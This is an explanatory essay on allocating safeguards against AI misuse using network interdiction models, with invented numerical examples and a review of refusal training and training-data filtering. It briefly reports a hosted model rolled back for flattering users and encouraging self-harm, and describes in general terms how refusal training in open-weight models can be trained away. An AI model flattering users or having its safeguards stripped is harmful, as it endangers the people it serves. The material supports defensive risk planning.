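# Where to Concentrate Safeguards Between AI Capability and Real-World Harm

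## The path from an AI capability to harm, and where it can be interrupted

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to run a fraud, break into a computer network or help make a weapon. Someone who sets out to do serious harm can rarely do it with an AI model alone. They usually still need materials, money or a way to reach a target, and then they have to carry out the act. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's capabilities as a source of risk, not the risk itself. The harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and how good the target's defences are.

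Safeguards take money and staff time and inconvenience legitimate users, so no one can put all of them everywhere. Defenders have to decide whether to work on the model, on access to it, or on the steps that follow. A defender here is anyone who places safeguards, such as an AI company, a supplier of laboratory materials, a bank or a government, and the adversary is the person trying to get past them. Operations research, the applied mathematics of allocating scarce resources, has a family of models for this kind of problem, called network interdiction. In these models, a defender with a limited budget chooses which links of a network to block or make harder to use, so that an adversary using the network does as badly as possible.

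### Three kinds of safeguard

A model-level safeguard changes what the model knows or will do. For example, a developer can train a chatbot to decline to write threatening letters. Developers can also filter the training data, as OpenAI did when it removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2 (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*). Removing knowledge that a model has already learned is harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, calls this ideal but so far technically elusive.

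Deployment-level safeguards are controls around a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and which users reach through a website or a programming interface. A familiar example is closing the account of a customer who keeps breaking the terms of service. Other examples are classifiers (programs that score requests or answers for likely harm), identity checks, and rules that reserve a risky capability for vetted users.

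Downstream safeguards sit outside the AI system and act on materials, money, targets or the response to harm. A spam filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, calls these "societal safeguards" and includes physical controls and supply chain security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives controls on laboratory reagents as an example. Interest in downstream safeguards has grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made societal resilience a fourth pillar alongside risk assessment, development and control, arguing that rising misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was insufficient.

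*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) groups measures differently. It puts model-level and deployment-level measures together as "capability-modifying interventions" and classes all later measures as adaptation, which it divides by what they prevent. In its example of targeted phishing, a company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), warn staff about suspicious messages (defence), or limit the damage from stolen data (remedy).

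The difference between model-level and deployment-level measures matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer no longer controls its use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because copies are already on other people's machines. A developer also cannot monitor how people use those copies, close accounts, or require that a filter stay switched on. The remaining protections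 are those the developer built into the parameters, which users can modify, and downstream safeguards, which work as before.

Openness also has benefits. Casper and colleagues point to independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, a near-frontier model that outsiders could study because its weights were public. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability.

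### Uplift: compared with what?

Counting harm that would have happened anyway overstates the risk from AI. Researchers therefore ask about uplift, which is how much an AI system increases risk compared with the system being unavailable. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) called this marginal risk and criticised earlier warnings for not properly accounting for it. It faulted one biosecurity study for not analysing what a lone individual could do without AI models, and for leaving out existing defences such as controls on the purchase of raw materials.

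*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses the expected yearly harm along one pathway as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. Uplift is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all pathways. In an invented example with one pathway, there are 10 attempts a year without AI, each with a 2% chance of causing 100 units of harm, so expected harm is 20 units. If AI raises the attempts to 15 and the chance to 4%, expected harm is 60 units and the uplift is 40.

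A model-level safeguard can remove only the harm that AI adds, while a downstream measure can also reduce harm that would occur without AI. In the same example, a perfect model-level safeguard lowers expected harm from 60 to 20, because the adversary can still do whatever was possible without AI. A downstream measure that halves the harm from each success lowers it from 60 to 30, and would also have lowered the original 20 to 10. The uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats societal measures this way, as lowering either the harm from a successful attempt or the chance of success, including the chance for an adversary with no AI help. Which of the two measures is the better choice depends on their cost and on how large the uplift is relative to the baseline.

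Estimates of real uplift are still rough. The most detailed public attempt for cyber attacks is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine risk models, set a baseline with little or no use of AI, and asked experts (and language models playing experts) how a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage. Seven of the nine models showed uplift from the AI systems of the time. No single factor drove it, and neither novices nor skilled attackers consistently gained more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and there is more reason to follow that advice now that the AI systems they considered are over a year old.

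### The Misuse Chain and its trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell's "Misuse Chain" is the usual description of the path from AI capability to harm. An actor acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse causes harm, and society then responds. Interventions can therefore modify capabilities, mitigate harm or respond to it.

The capability stage of a propaganda campaign on social media includes both a language model that writes the posts and accounts that look authentic, because posts have no effect if nobody sees them. A platform can intervene at this stage by asking for identification or charging a small fee per account. Once the campaign is running, the platform can slow the spread of the posts or label them. Penalties and rule changes come later. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Harvard student who in 2019 used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to an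 Idaho consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The student told the authorities, and, partly in response, the federal government added tests to its comment portal to tell humans from machines, which can also hinder later misuse.

The capability stage of the Misuse Chain covers every input the actor needs. Export controls on chemicals therefore count as capability interventions, even though they are downstream safeguards in the sense used above. An early measure can also make a later one more effective. For example, marking a model's output so that others can recognise it helps platforms label the content and investigators trace it, although the mark does not prevent anyone from misusing the model.

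Acting early has a price. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, and Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as a product:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio compares how hard the intervention hits each of them: the share of misuses it catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, times the average effect on a misuse it catches over the average effect on a legitimate use. (The paper's verbal definition has this ratio the other way up, but only the version in its formula fits the argument that higher is better.)

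Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and that it does 500 times as much harm as a single legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.5. A filter that blocks 80% of misuses and 4% of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 20. The product is 10, so the filter prevents ten units of harm for each unit of benefit it destroys. If it blocked 26% of misuses and 9% of legitimate uses, the product would fall to about 1.4, and the filter would hardly be worthwhile after including the cost of running it. Those two percentages are the actual true and false positive rates of an early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, which Anderljung and Hazell suspected was not targeted enough.

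Restrictions on capabilities tend to be poorly targeted because they act so far from the eventual harm. A provider asked about a computer network's weak points often cannot tell whether the user wants to break into the network or protect it. Somebody who intervenes later can see what the user did with the answer. Anderljung and Hazell think this is partly why societies mostly punish crimes rather than try to pre-empt them. They still favour restricting capabilities when later measures are too weak, the harm is very large, or a well-targeted restriction exists. They use nuclear weapons as an example of the first condition, because defence against them is so difficult that states try to stop the capability from spreading.

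AI companies now face this trade-off routinely. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and it offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models that scores both sides of the trade-off. The test includes 144 harmless questions close to the boundary, which a model should always answer, and 149 questions on dual-use research, which it should answer for verified researchers but refuse for the general public. Because the right response to the dual-use questions depends on who is asking, training the model to refuse is not enough without some check on identity.

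### Why a list of stages is not enough

The Misuse Chain shows where safeguards could go but is much less help in choosing among them. The trade-off formula assesses one intervention at a time, contains no budget, and takes the adversary's behaviour as given. The same limits apply to the longer chain in Bernardi and colleagues (development, diffusion, use, initial harm, impact) and to the three-step pathway of hazard, event and consequence in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which marks places for measures upstream, downstream and further downstream.

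These lists mainly leave out substitutes. A stage can usually be completed in several ways, but the lists show it as one necessary step in a sequence, so every stage looks as if it could stop the adversary. If one company's model refuses, another company's may not, and the adversary may also manage with a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. Anterola and colleagues note that the leading AI companies concede a version of this in their own safety frameworks, where they acknowledge that one firm's protections do less good when other firms lack comparable ones.

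A network shows the adversary's alternatives explicitly. Each arc in it is one step the adversary can take, and a route is a sequence of arcs from the start to the harm. A cut is a set of arcs whose removal leaves no route. In the following abstract example, the costs are invented, and any option at one stage can follow any option at the stage before.

| Stage | Options open to the adversary | Cost of blocking each | Cost of blocking the whole stage |
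|---|---|---|---|
| Getting help | 3 | 2, 2 and 5 | 9 |
| Obtaining an input | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Carrying out the act | 2 | 4 and 4 | 8 |

There are six routes (3 × 1 × 2), and a defender with 6 units of resources can close them all by blocking the single input. That input is a chokepoint, a step that most or all routes must use and that is hard to replace. If the defender instead starts with the first stage and blocks the two options that take only 2 units each, the adversary uses the third.

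Now suppose a second source of the input appears, which costs 5 to block. Closing that stage now costs 11, so the cheapest cut is at the final stage, which costs 8. The defender can't afford that, and the best remaining plan is to make the adversary's best route slower, costlier or less likely to work. The list of stages is the same in both cases, so the list alone doesn't show this change.

Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of steps that must all succeed. For alternatives, they calculate the probability that at least one works, which for two independent options with success probabilities p and q is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If each option has a 50% chance, an adversary who can try both succeeds 75% of the time, and blocking one completely still leaves a 50% chance.

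In computer security, *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) argued that a defender should consider the alternative plans an attacker could adopt in response to each possible defence, including variations nobody has yet seen, and choose a defence accordingly.

### What researchers have and have not modelled

As of December 2026, no published study appears to solve an interdiction model over the whole path from an AI capability, through materials and money, to the harm, though several cover part of it.

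Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use a similar method. They model security as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. The defender divides spending between finding flaws in an AI system before an attacker does and repairing them after a compromise, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. They solve for the lowest spending that deters an attack and for the conditions under which the defender should fund one activity, both or neither. Their model covers only what happens inside the AI system. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose related games for allocating scarce oversight across training, evaluation and deployment. They set out research directions but do not solve a model of the path from capability to harm, and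 they leave out materials, payments and emergency response.

At the other end, *Structured but Fragile* (2026) poses a true interdiction-type problem, in which a defender chooses security controls within a budget to make the attacker's best route through an organisation's network as unpromising as possible. The problem covers a single organisation and is meant as a yardstick for judging language models' security advice.

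Researchers who do trace the path from capability to harm mostly estimate risk and don't address how to allocate safeguards. Murray and colleagues estimate risk for cyber attacks. Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. They set it at 1 for public access through an API, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights, but these values are illustrative guesses. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to support any number. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) arranges safeguards in layers, from the AI model to DNA synthesis and procurement, and argues that no single layer is sufficient. This is sound advice, but it leaves open how much to devote to each layer.

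Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues trace AI risk modelling to five research traditions: probabilistic safety engineering, the analysis of catastrophic AI risk, cybersecurity risk quantification, Bayesian causal inference, and work on intolerable-risk thresholds. Interdiction is not among them. They also observe that most current models represent one likely attack pathway against a fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other.

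Working out where on this path a safeguard does the most good therefore means combining two literatures that developed separately. One offers well-developed mathematics for adversaries who choose their routes, created for systems such as power grids and supply networks. The other offers some knowledge of AI models, laboratories and fraud, but seldom represents them as networks with weighted links. Conclusions carried over from the first to the second are inferences by analogy, and they depend on the network one draws. They may not need very precise numbers, though. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank interventions in the same order, and that rough, directional estimates may be good enough for setting priorities even where they are far too weak for declaring a system safe.

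## How network interdiction models choose what to block

A network interdiction model nests the adversary's decision inside the defender's. The defender first chooses which arcs to safeguard, and the adversary then sees those safeguards and takes the best remaining route. To judge a plan, the defender therefore has to work out the adversary's best reply to it.

In symbols, let xₖ be 1 if the defender puts a safeguard on arc k and 0 if not. A safeguard on arc k costs bₖ, and the defender can spend B in total. The problem is then

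minimise over x: [the most the adversary can achieve, given x], with Σ bₖxₖ ≤ B

where Σ means the sum over all arcs. Mathematicians call this a two-level or bilevel problem, because the expression in brackets is an optimisation problem of its own. The order of moves is that of a Stackelberg game, with the defender as leader and the adversary as follower.

The two-level calculation assumes a very capable adversary, who sees the defender's whole plan and finds the best way round it. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan, 2009) argues for the opposite extreme, an adversary who moves in the same way whatever the defender does. Its example is bank robbers on the run, who do not know where the police have put roadblocks and have no time to compute the best way round them. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction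 Games* (Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, 2018) lets both sides move at once and randomise. For any single plan, the two-level calculation is the cautious one, since an adversary who knows less can do no better than one who sees everything. But the plan it picks may not be the one that would work best against an adversary who never reacts.

### From railway lines to drug routes

Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, trace one of the earliest network interdiction problems to Cold War work from 1955 and 1956 on rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe. The aim was to find the least effort needed to stop the traffic completely.

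An attacker often lacks the means to stop everything, so the next problem was choosing what to hit. In *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Wollmer (1963) found that the best target depends on how many trains the enemy has. An enemy with unlimited trains uses the whole railway, so the attacker should hit the link whose loss most reduces the number of trains that can get through. If the enemy has few trains, the attacker should hit the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes.

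Wollmer (1964), in *Removing Arcs from a Network*, generalized the capacity question by asking which n arcs, if removed, would reduce the maximum flow the most. The paper has no adversary. Wollmer had in mind roads closed by repairs or accidents, and thought the method might also help in deciding where to build new ones. Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) again includes an adversary, who tries to push as much as possible through the network while an interdictor with limited resources tries to keep that maximum low. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, applied the same approach to an adversary who wants the shortest route.

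*A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) describes how researchers had moved on to problems with incomplete information, random outcomes and repeated play. The models below are the simpler ones on which that work builds. They differ in what the adversary wants, so they suit different kinds of harm. Researchers developed them with trains, smugglers and infrastructure in mind, so they apply to AI misuse by analogy.

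### Maximum flow, for crime that pays by volume

Here every arc has a capacity uₖ, the most that can pass along it in a given time. The adversary uses all open routes at once, and a blocked arc carries nothing. The defender's problem is

minimise over x: [the maximum flow from start to end, with 0 ≤ flow on arc k ≤ uₖ(1 − xₖ)]

within the same budget limit, and with the rule that whatever flows into an intermediate point must flow out again.

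Drug trafficking is a common application of these models. Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026), in *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, start from a network of 156 places and 1,006 possible links that runs from Colombia through Central America to Mexico. Nobody knows the real network, and the paper finds that the best places to intervene vary a good deal between plausible versions of it. Large-scale fraud is similar in that the damage grows with the number of transactions, and an offender who loses one channel loses part of the business and carries on with the rest.

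The central result, the max-flow min-cut theorem, is that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Every route uses at least one arc of any cut, so the total flow cannot exceed the combined capacity of a cut's arcs. Suppose transactions must pass through two stages. The first has three channels, with capacities of 50, 30 and 20 a day, and the second has two, with capacities of 60 each. The stages can carry 100 and 120 a day, so the maximum flow is 100 a day.

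A wider stage can be a better target than the narrowest one if it has fewer channels. If the defender can block any two channels, blocking the two largest in the narrower first stage leaves a flow of 20, while blocking both channels in the second stage leaves no flow. If the defender can block only one channel, the first stage is the better target. Royset and Wood prove that, in general, the defender's problem is the same as finding the cut with the least capacity left after removing as much of it as the budget allows.

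The theorem also solves the older problem of stopping everything. If we replace each arc's capacity with the cost of blocking it, the smallest cut is the cheapest complete blockade. This gives the costs of 6 and then 8 in the three-stage example of the previous section, and computers can do the calculation quickly even for very large networks. The calculation becomes hard only when the defender can't afford a complete blockade.

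### Shortest path, for attempts limited by time or money

In the shortest-path version each arc has a length cₖ, which can stand for days, money or effort. A safeguard adds dₖ to it. The adversary takes the route with the smallest total, and the defender tries to make that total as large as possible:

maximise over x: [the smallest value, over all routes, of Σ (cₖ + dₖxₖ)]

where the sum now runs over the arcs of the route. To represent an arc that is completely closed, modellers usually add a length so great that no adversary would choose it.

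This approach suits attempts that fail because the adversary lacks the patience, skill or money to finish. An offender who wants a quick return may give up if an identity check turns an afternoon's work into three weeks. The formula doesn't include the point at which the adversary gives up, so an analyst has to compare the length of the best remaining route with an estimate of the adversary's limits.

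A safeguard that slows only some routes can delay an adversary by no more than the difference in time between the quickest route and the quickest one that avoids the safeguard. Suppose an adversary has two routes, one taking 10 days and the other 14. Adding 30 days to a step used only by the first route delays the adversary by 4 days, because the adversary switches to the second. Adding 6 days to a step used by both routes delays the adversary by the full 6 days.

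Some undertakings require several things at the same time, such as money, materials and a workplace, so they can't be modelled as a route, which is a sequence of steps. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) instead model the adversary as a project manager who has to complete a set of tasks, for example in a weapons programme, while the defender pays to delay some of them. Delaying a task helps the defender only if it delays the whole project. If the materials arrive in 20 days and the workplace is ready in 50, delaying the materials by another 20 days does not change when the project finishes.

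### Most reliable route, for rare catastrophic attempts

With a harm so large that one success would be a disaster, volume and delay matter less than the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each arc therefore has a pass probability, the chance of getting through that step. Let it be pₖ without a safeguard and qₖ with one. The adversary takes the route with the highest chance of success, and the defender tries to make that chance small:

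minimise over x: [the largest value, over all routes, of the product of the pass probabilities]

using qₖ for the arcs with a safeguard and pₖ for the others. Towle and Luedtke (2017), in *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem*, work on this version, which other researchers have used to study the smuggling of nuclear material. There the safeguards are sensors at crossings, and the pass probability is the chance of crossing undetected.

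The product is the P in Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm, N × P × h. Lowering P lowers expected harm in proportion if the number of attempts N and the harm h stay the same. A safeguard that deters attempts would also lower N, but this version omits that benefit.

Logarithms connect it to the shortest-path version. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for a route with three steps

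−ln(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) = (−ln p₁) + (−ln p₂) + (−ln p₃)

Each step is an arc of length −ln(p), where p is the probability that the step succeeds. The minus sign makes the length positive when p is below 1, since the logarithm is then negative. A certain step has length 0 and less likely steps are longer, so the most reliable route is the shortest one. A safeguard that lowers a step's probability from p to q adds ln(p/q) to its length. Towle and Luedtke point out that this conversion fails if a safeguard cuts a probability to zero, because zero has no logarithm.

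Multiplying the probabilities of passing each step gives the correct chance of success only if the steps are independent, as Towle and Luedtke assume. That assumption is doubtful for human adversaries, because someone who passes one step is probably better than average at the next. Suppose half of all adversaries pass each of two steps with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average pass probability is 0.5 at both steps, so multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 25%. The true rate is 41%, and nearly all of the successes come from the more capable half.

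### A worked example

This example uses an abstract network with three stages and invented pass probabilities. The adversary first needs assistance, and can get it from a hosted model (0.8), from an open-weight model (0.6) or without any AI (0.2). Acquisition and completion then each succeed with probability 0.5. The adversary's best route uses the hosted model and succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20.

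The defender is considering two safeguards. One, on the hosted model, cuts its pass probability from 0.8 to 0.08. The other, screening at acquisition, is much weaker and cuts the pass probability there from 0.5 to 0.2. There may also be an unscreened supplier, from whom acquisition succeeds with probability 0.4. The table gives the adversary's chance of success in each case.

| Safeguards | Adversary stays on the original route | Adversary switches, no unscreened supplier | Adversary switches, unscreened supplier exists |
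|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hosted model | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Screening at acquisition | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Against an adversary who does not switch, the safeguard on the hosted model is clearly better, leaving 0.02 compared with 0.08 for screening. If the adversary can switch, most of that benefit disappears, because the open-weight model gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Screening is then better at 0.08, although it is the weaker measure, because every route goes through it. If there is also an unscreened supplier, screening leaves 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, and the safeguard on the hosted model is again better, by a small margin.

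The safeguard on the hosted model adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the length of its arc, but the defender gains only 0.29 because the route through the open-weight model is only that much longer than the original one. Screening adds 0.92 to every route if there is no way around it, but only 0.22 if the unscreened supplier is available.

The ranking of the two safeguards therefore depends more on the available substitutes than on how strong each safeguard is. The safeguard on the hosted model would reduce risk by the same amount whether it lowered the model's pass probability to 0.6, to 0.08 as it does here, or to zero. Strength matters when there is no substitute. Without the unscreened supplier, screening would reduce risk more than the hosted-model safeguard only if it brought the pass probability at acquisition below 0.375, and each additional reduction in that probability would lower the risk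 further.

Using both safeguards is better than using either alone, and their effects multiply because they act on different stages. If there is no unscreened supplier, the first safeguard multiplies the adversary's chance of success by 0.75, the second multiplies it by 0.4, and the two together multiply it by 0.3. Safeguards on alternatives within one stage combine differently. In this network, a safeguard on the open-weight model alone, if one existed, would achieve nothing because the adversary already prefers the hosted model. It would help only if the hosted model had a safeguard too.

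The same thing makes uplift harder to measure. Removing only the hosted model would lower the adversary's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.15, so its uplift is 0.05. Removing only the open-weight model would change nothing, so its uplift is zero. Removing both would lower the chance to 0.05, so their combined uplift is 0.15. Two developers who each assessed their own model correctly would together account for only a third of the risk that AI adds.

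Adversaries can start at different places. Towle and Luedtke treat the start and end of the route as random to the defender, and minimise the average chance of success over the possibilities. Suppose half of the adversaries in the example are experts who need no assistance and begin at acquisition, where their chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average without safeguards is then 0.225. The safeguard on the hosted model lowers it only to 0.20, while screening (with no unscreened supplier) lowers it to 0.09. The case for safeguarding the later stage gets stronger as the share of experts among likely adversaries rises.

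All of these figures are for one attempt on one route. An adversary who can try again after failing has a better chance than the table shows.

### How hard the calculation is

Two possible safeguards give four plans, since each can be used or left out, and an analyst can compare those by hand. Each additional safeguard doubles the number of plans, so 20 safeguards give about a million and 50 give about a million billion.

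Some methods are better than listing every plan, but researchers know of none that is fast on every network. Wood proved that the flow version is strongly NP-complete, and Royset and Wood note that this remains true even if every arc takes the same resources to block. In practice, strong NP-completeness means that the computing time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. The shortest-path version is NP-hard, which means the same in practice, and Croella, Furini and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* that this holds even with a single start and a single end. The most-reliable-route version is also hard, because logarithms convert between it and the shortest-path version. Gupta and colleagues add that for the flow version, even an approximation guaranteed to be good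 is hard to compute.

Some special cases are easier. Wollmer's 1964 method is fast, according to *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013), but it needs a planar network, one that can be drawn without arcs crossing. Such a network has a corresponding network, called its dual, in which every cut becomes a route, so the best cut can be found by searching for a shortest path. The shortest-path version of the interdiction problem also becomes easy if the defender can lengthen arcs by any amount instead of making a yes-or-no decision about each one. Croella and colleagues credit that result to work from the 1970s.

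Much of the difficulty comes from how safeguards depend on each other. Suppose the example had two equally good suppliers, each with a pass probability of 0.5. Screening one would leave the adversary's chance at 0.20, while screening both would lower it to 0.08. A defender who always chooses the single measure with the largest immediate benefit would therefore never screen the first supplier. Gutfraind and colleagues prove that, against an adversary who doesn't react, this step-by-step method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible chance of stopping the adversary, because each safeguard adds less than it would have added earlier. They show that this guarantee does not hold for the standard problem, in which the adversary looks for the best remaining path.

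Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle in modeling the path from AI capability to harm, since the network might have only a few dozen arcs. With 50 candidate safeguards and money for any five, there are 2,118,760 possible choices, and an ordinary computer can find the adversary's best reply to each. Obtaining the pass probabilities and the list of substitutes is far harder.

Larger networks, such as a country's roads or a company's computers, need more elaborate methods. One method uses the max-flow min-cut theorem, which states that the largest flow through a network equals the capacity of its smallest cut. The adversary's search for the largest flow can therefore be replaced with a search for the smallest cut. Both levels are then minimisations, and standard software can handle them as a single problem.

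Another method is to build up the list of routes gradually, as Towle and Luedtke do in one of their two approaches. In the example, with money for one safeguard and an unscreened supplier in the network, it would go like this:

1. The defender starts with the original route only, and protects the hosted model, which appears to leave 0.02.
2. The adversary's best reply is the open-weight model, at 0.15. With that route on the list, screening looks better, at 0.08.
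3. The adversary's best reply to screening is the unscreened supplier, at 0.16. With that on the list too, the defender goes back to the hosted model.
4. The best reply is again the open-weight model at 0.15, which is already on the list, so the search stops.

This answer is optimal, even though the defender examined only three of the six routes. In a large network, the defender may be able to skip a huge number of routes, though this isn't guaranteed.

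How well such methods work depends a great deal on technical details such as the extra length used to represent a closed arc. Croella and colleagues tested ways of choosing this length in a problem where the defender tries to lengthen the shortest paths between all pairs of points. If it is too small, the adversary in the model goes through arcs that are supposed to be closed. If it is too large, it becomes much harder for the software to prove that a plan is optimal. With a limit of 30 minutes per case, their best rule solved 190 of 229 test cases, compared with 52 for the traditional practice of adding the same large number everywhere.

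A near-optimal plan is often good enough. Royset and Wood typically accept one within 1% or 5% of the optimum. An error of that size hardly matters for AI misuse, where estimates of a pass probability could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

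## Safeguards in the model and around its deployment

The worked example above assumed that a safeguard cut the hosted model's pass probability from 0.8 to 0.08. Nobody has such a figure for a real safeguard. Researchers instead measure how much extra training it takes to undo a safeguard, or how much time or money a skilled tester needs to get past it. These measurements fit the shortest-path version better than the most-reliable-route version because they describe how much a safeguard lengthens an arc.

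### Filtering training data and training a model to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then trains it further to act as an assistant. Data filtering is part of the first stage: the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. During the second stage, the developer can add refusal training, giving the model dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining them, which makes later refusals more likely.

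Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether filtering the training data lasts longer. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). One model learned from the full collection. For the others, the researchers removed text on biology that could have weapons uses. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8.4% of the main collection. The stricter filter removed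 all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a classifier rechecked those flagged for the last phase of training and restored nearly half of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models with questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the test and showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the filtered subject. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

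O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not many, since someone who can run a hundred can run thousands more with little extra effort. They think the scarcity of good training text may be the larger obstacle. The research dataset behind their experiment, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost its creators more than $200,000. In interdiction terms, filtering lengthens the arc but does not close it, and nobody yet knows how much it lengthens the arc for an adversary who needs real rather than stand-in knowledge. The experiment also used small models and a multiple-choice test, which measures only what a model can recall.

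Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use information it is given later, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. They see an advantage in this limitation for hosted models, because a provider could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive material only for trusted users.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a biology article with two medical sentences would lose only those sentences. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the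 computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exams and about as well as unfiltered models in other subjects, including biology. But 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the trend would have to continue a long way to apply to the most capable models.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject in order to refuse well. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports the opposite: refusals tend to become more precise when a model retains more of the hazardous subject. It proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a marker in front of each one. The two findings may partly reflect different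 tasks, since declining all medical questions is easier than picking out the few dangerous ones in virology. Precision is important for a hosted model with many legitimate users in biology, so its developer might reasonably prefer marking. If the weights are public, keeping the knowledge out of the model protects better than a refusal that users can train away.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues compare their study with studies of filtering toxic text, which found that it sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a general willingness to be rude or to help with harmful requests can develop without any particular document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow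 behaviours, and that cost and filtering errors make it difficult on very large datasets. Filtering might therefore deny an adversary specialised scientific help, but it would do little to stop a fraudster who only needs fluent and persuasive messages.

### How long a safeguard on closed models can last

If open-weight models reach a given capability six months after closed ones, a safeguard used only on closed models can keep that capability from adversaries for about six months. As closed models advance, the safeguard still covers the newer capabilities that open-weight models have not yet reached.

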